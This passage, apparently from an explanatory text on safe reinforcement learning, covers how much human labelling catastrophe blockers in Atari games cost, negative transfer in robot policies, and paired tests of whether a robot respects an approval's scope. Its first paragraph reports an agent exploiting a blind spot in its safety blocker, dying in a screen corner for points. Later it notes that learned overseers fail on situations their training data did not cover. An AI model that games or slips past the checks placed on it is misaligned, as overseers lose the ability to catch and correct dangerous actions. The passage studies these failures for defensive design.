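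In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents then learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed because the agent discovered it could earn more points by dying in an unusual corner of the screen, where the blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth.

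They estimate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ would have been about 100,000 and the same job would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent explores many rooms, the researchers estimate at least a year. Labelling gets more expensive as the agent gets safer, because the person has to watch longer to see each dangerous action.

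If each case at the industrial site took as much labelling as Pong, 72 cases would require about 320 hours and 2,880 would require about 12,700, or more than six years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues suggest reducing ρ by seeking out catastrophes, for instance in simulation. *UniIntervene++* (2026) instead moves much of the work to a second learned agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, though a person can still take over. This could save a lot of labour, but a learned overseer can fail in situations its training data didn't cover, as one did in Road Runner.

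### When sharing makes learning worse

Narrower sharing doesn't always cost more data. In negative transfer, learning one thing makes a policy worse at another, and keeping the two apart can then save data. Suppose one type of valve handle needs a torque of 20 newton-metres and another needs 30, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The robot measures each type n times. If it learns the types separately, the mean squared error of each estimate is 20²/n. If it pools them, it has twice as many measurements, but they average towards 25, which is wrong by 5 for both types. The mean squared error is then 20²/(2n) + 5². In general, with a difference d between the types and a standard deviation σ, separate learning is more accurate once

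n > 2σ² / d².

In this example, learning each type of handle separately is better once the robot has more than 8 measurements of each type. With fewer, pooling is better because the random errors matter more than the difference between the types. After 16 measurements of each type, the typical error of separate learning is 5 newton-metres, and pooling can't do better than that with any number of measurements.

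Korniak and colleagues observed negative transfer when two methods that updated a robot's policy left it much worse than the original model at picking up wine bottles, which were never among the training objects. One succeeded in only 12% of attempts, even after training on 144 tasks. Another method left the policy unchanged and trained a separate network to choose among 32 actions the policy proposed. It succeeded with wine bottles in 44% of attempts. But it did worse on average across new objects than the method that scored 12%, so the researchers couldn't avoid the damage without giving up useful learning.

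Limiting which parameters to train produced a similar trade-off. In one experiment with 64 tasks, training the whole model reduced success with new objects by 10.6 percentage points compared with the original, while training only the part that produces movements reduced it by 2.2 points. However, training the whole model gave success rates more than 12 points higher on the training tasks and in new rooms. A designer who expects unfamiliar equipment might reasonably choose the restricted version even though it learns less.

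### Testing with pairs

To check whether a policy depends on the right features, designers can test it on pairs of situations that differ in only one feature. With the tank approval, the robot should still open the valve if testers change only its position, but not if they only fill the tank. Because nothing else differs, a consistent change in the robot's decision must come from that feature. Designers could not infer this from the log of forty cases, because all five conditions changed together.

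The four simple policies in the table show that both kinds of pair are necessary. A policy passes a pair only if it acts correctly in both situations.

| Policy | Pairs where it should open both valves | Pairs where it should open only the original |
|---|---|---|
| Opens every valve | 100% | 0% |
| Opens only in the original situation | 0% | 100% |
| Opens at random, half the time | 25% | 25% |
| Follows the approval's scope | 100% | 100% |

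The test needs both pairs that only move the valve and pairs that make the approval invalid. With only the first kind, a robot that drains anything would get full marks, and with only the second, so would a robot that asks about every new situation. The test should also require the correct action, not just the same action in both situations, or a robot that never opened a valve would pass every pair that only moves the valve. Shen's twin tasks, which differed only in the request limit, avoided these mistakes by scoring both work and compliance.

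Averaging the scores for the two kinds of pair can also hide a failure. At the site with 40 positions, 6 contents, 3 people and 4 tasks, testers can change one feature of the original case in 39 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 49 ways. If the approval covers every position but only the original contents, person and task, the robot should still open the valve in 39 pairs and leave it shut in 10. A robot that opens every valve would pass about 80% of the pairs but fail all 10 in which it should leave the valve shut. Designers should therefore report the two scores separately.

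Running trivial policies through the same test also helps. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) recommends comparing trained agents with one that acts at random on the same levels. In the Procgen game Heist, trained agents scored 2.88 on new levels and the random agent scored 3.15, so the trained agents showed no sign of having learned anything that transferred. In Miner, another Procgen game, where the random agent scored 1.17, trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Testers should therefore have the robot choose actions in the test the same way it will on site.

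Testing in pairs, where each changed case differs from the original in one feature, takes far fewer trials than testing every combination. At 300 trials per case, the original and its 49 changed cases need 15,000 trials, while all 2,880 combinations need 864,000. But pairs skip the 2,830 cases that differ from the original in two or more features, so a robot could pass every pair and still open a tank of oil when a contractor orders it during a pressure test. Testing every change of two features at once would add 421 cases, which is probably worthwhile for dangerous actions.

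Testing more pairs will not reveal a mistake about a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose the testers don't know that one valve drains into the river. They would treat a move to that valve as only a change of position and expect the robot to open it, so they would fail a robot that asked first and pass one that opened the valve and caused a spill.
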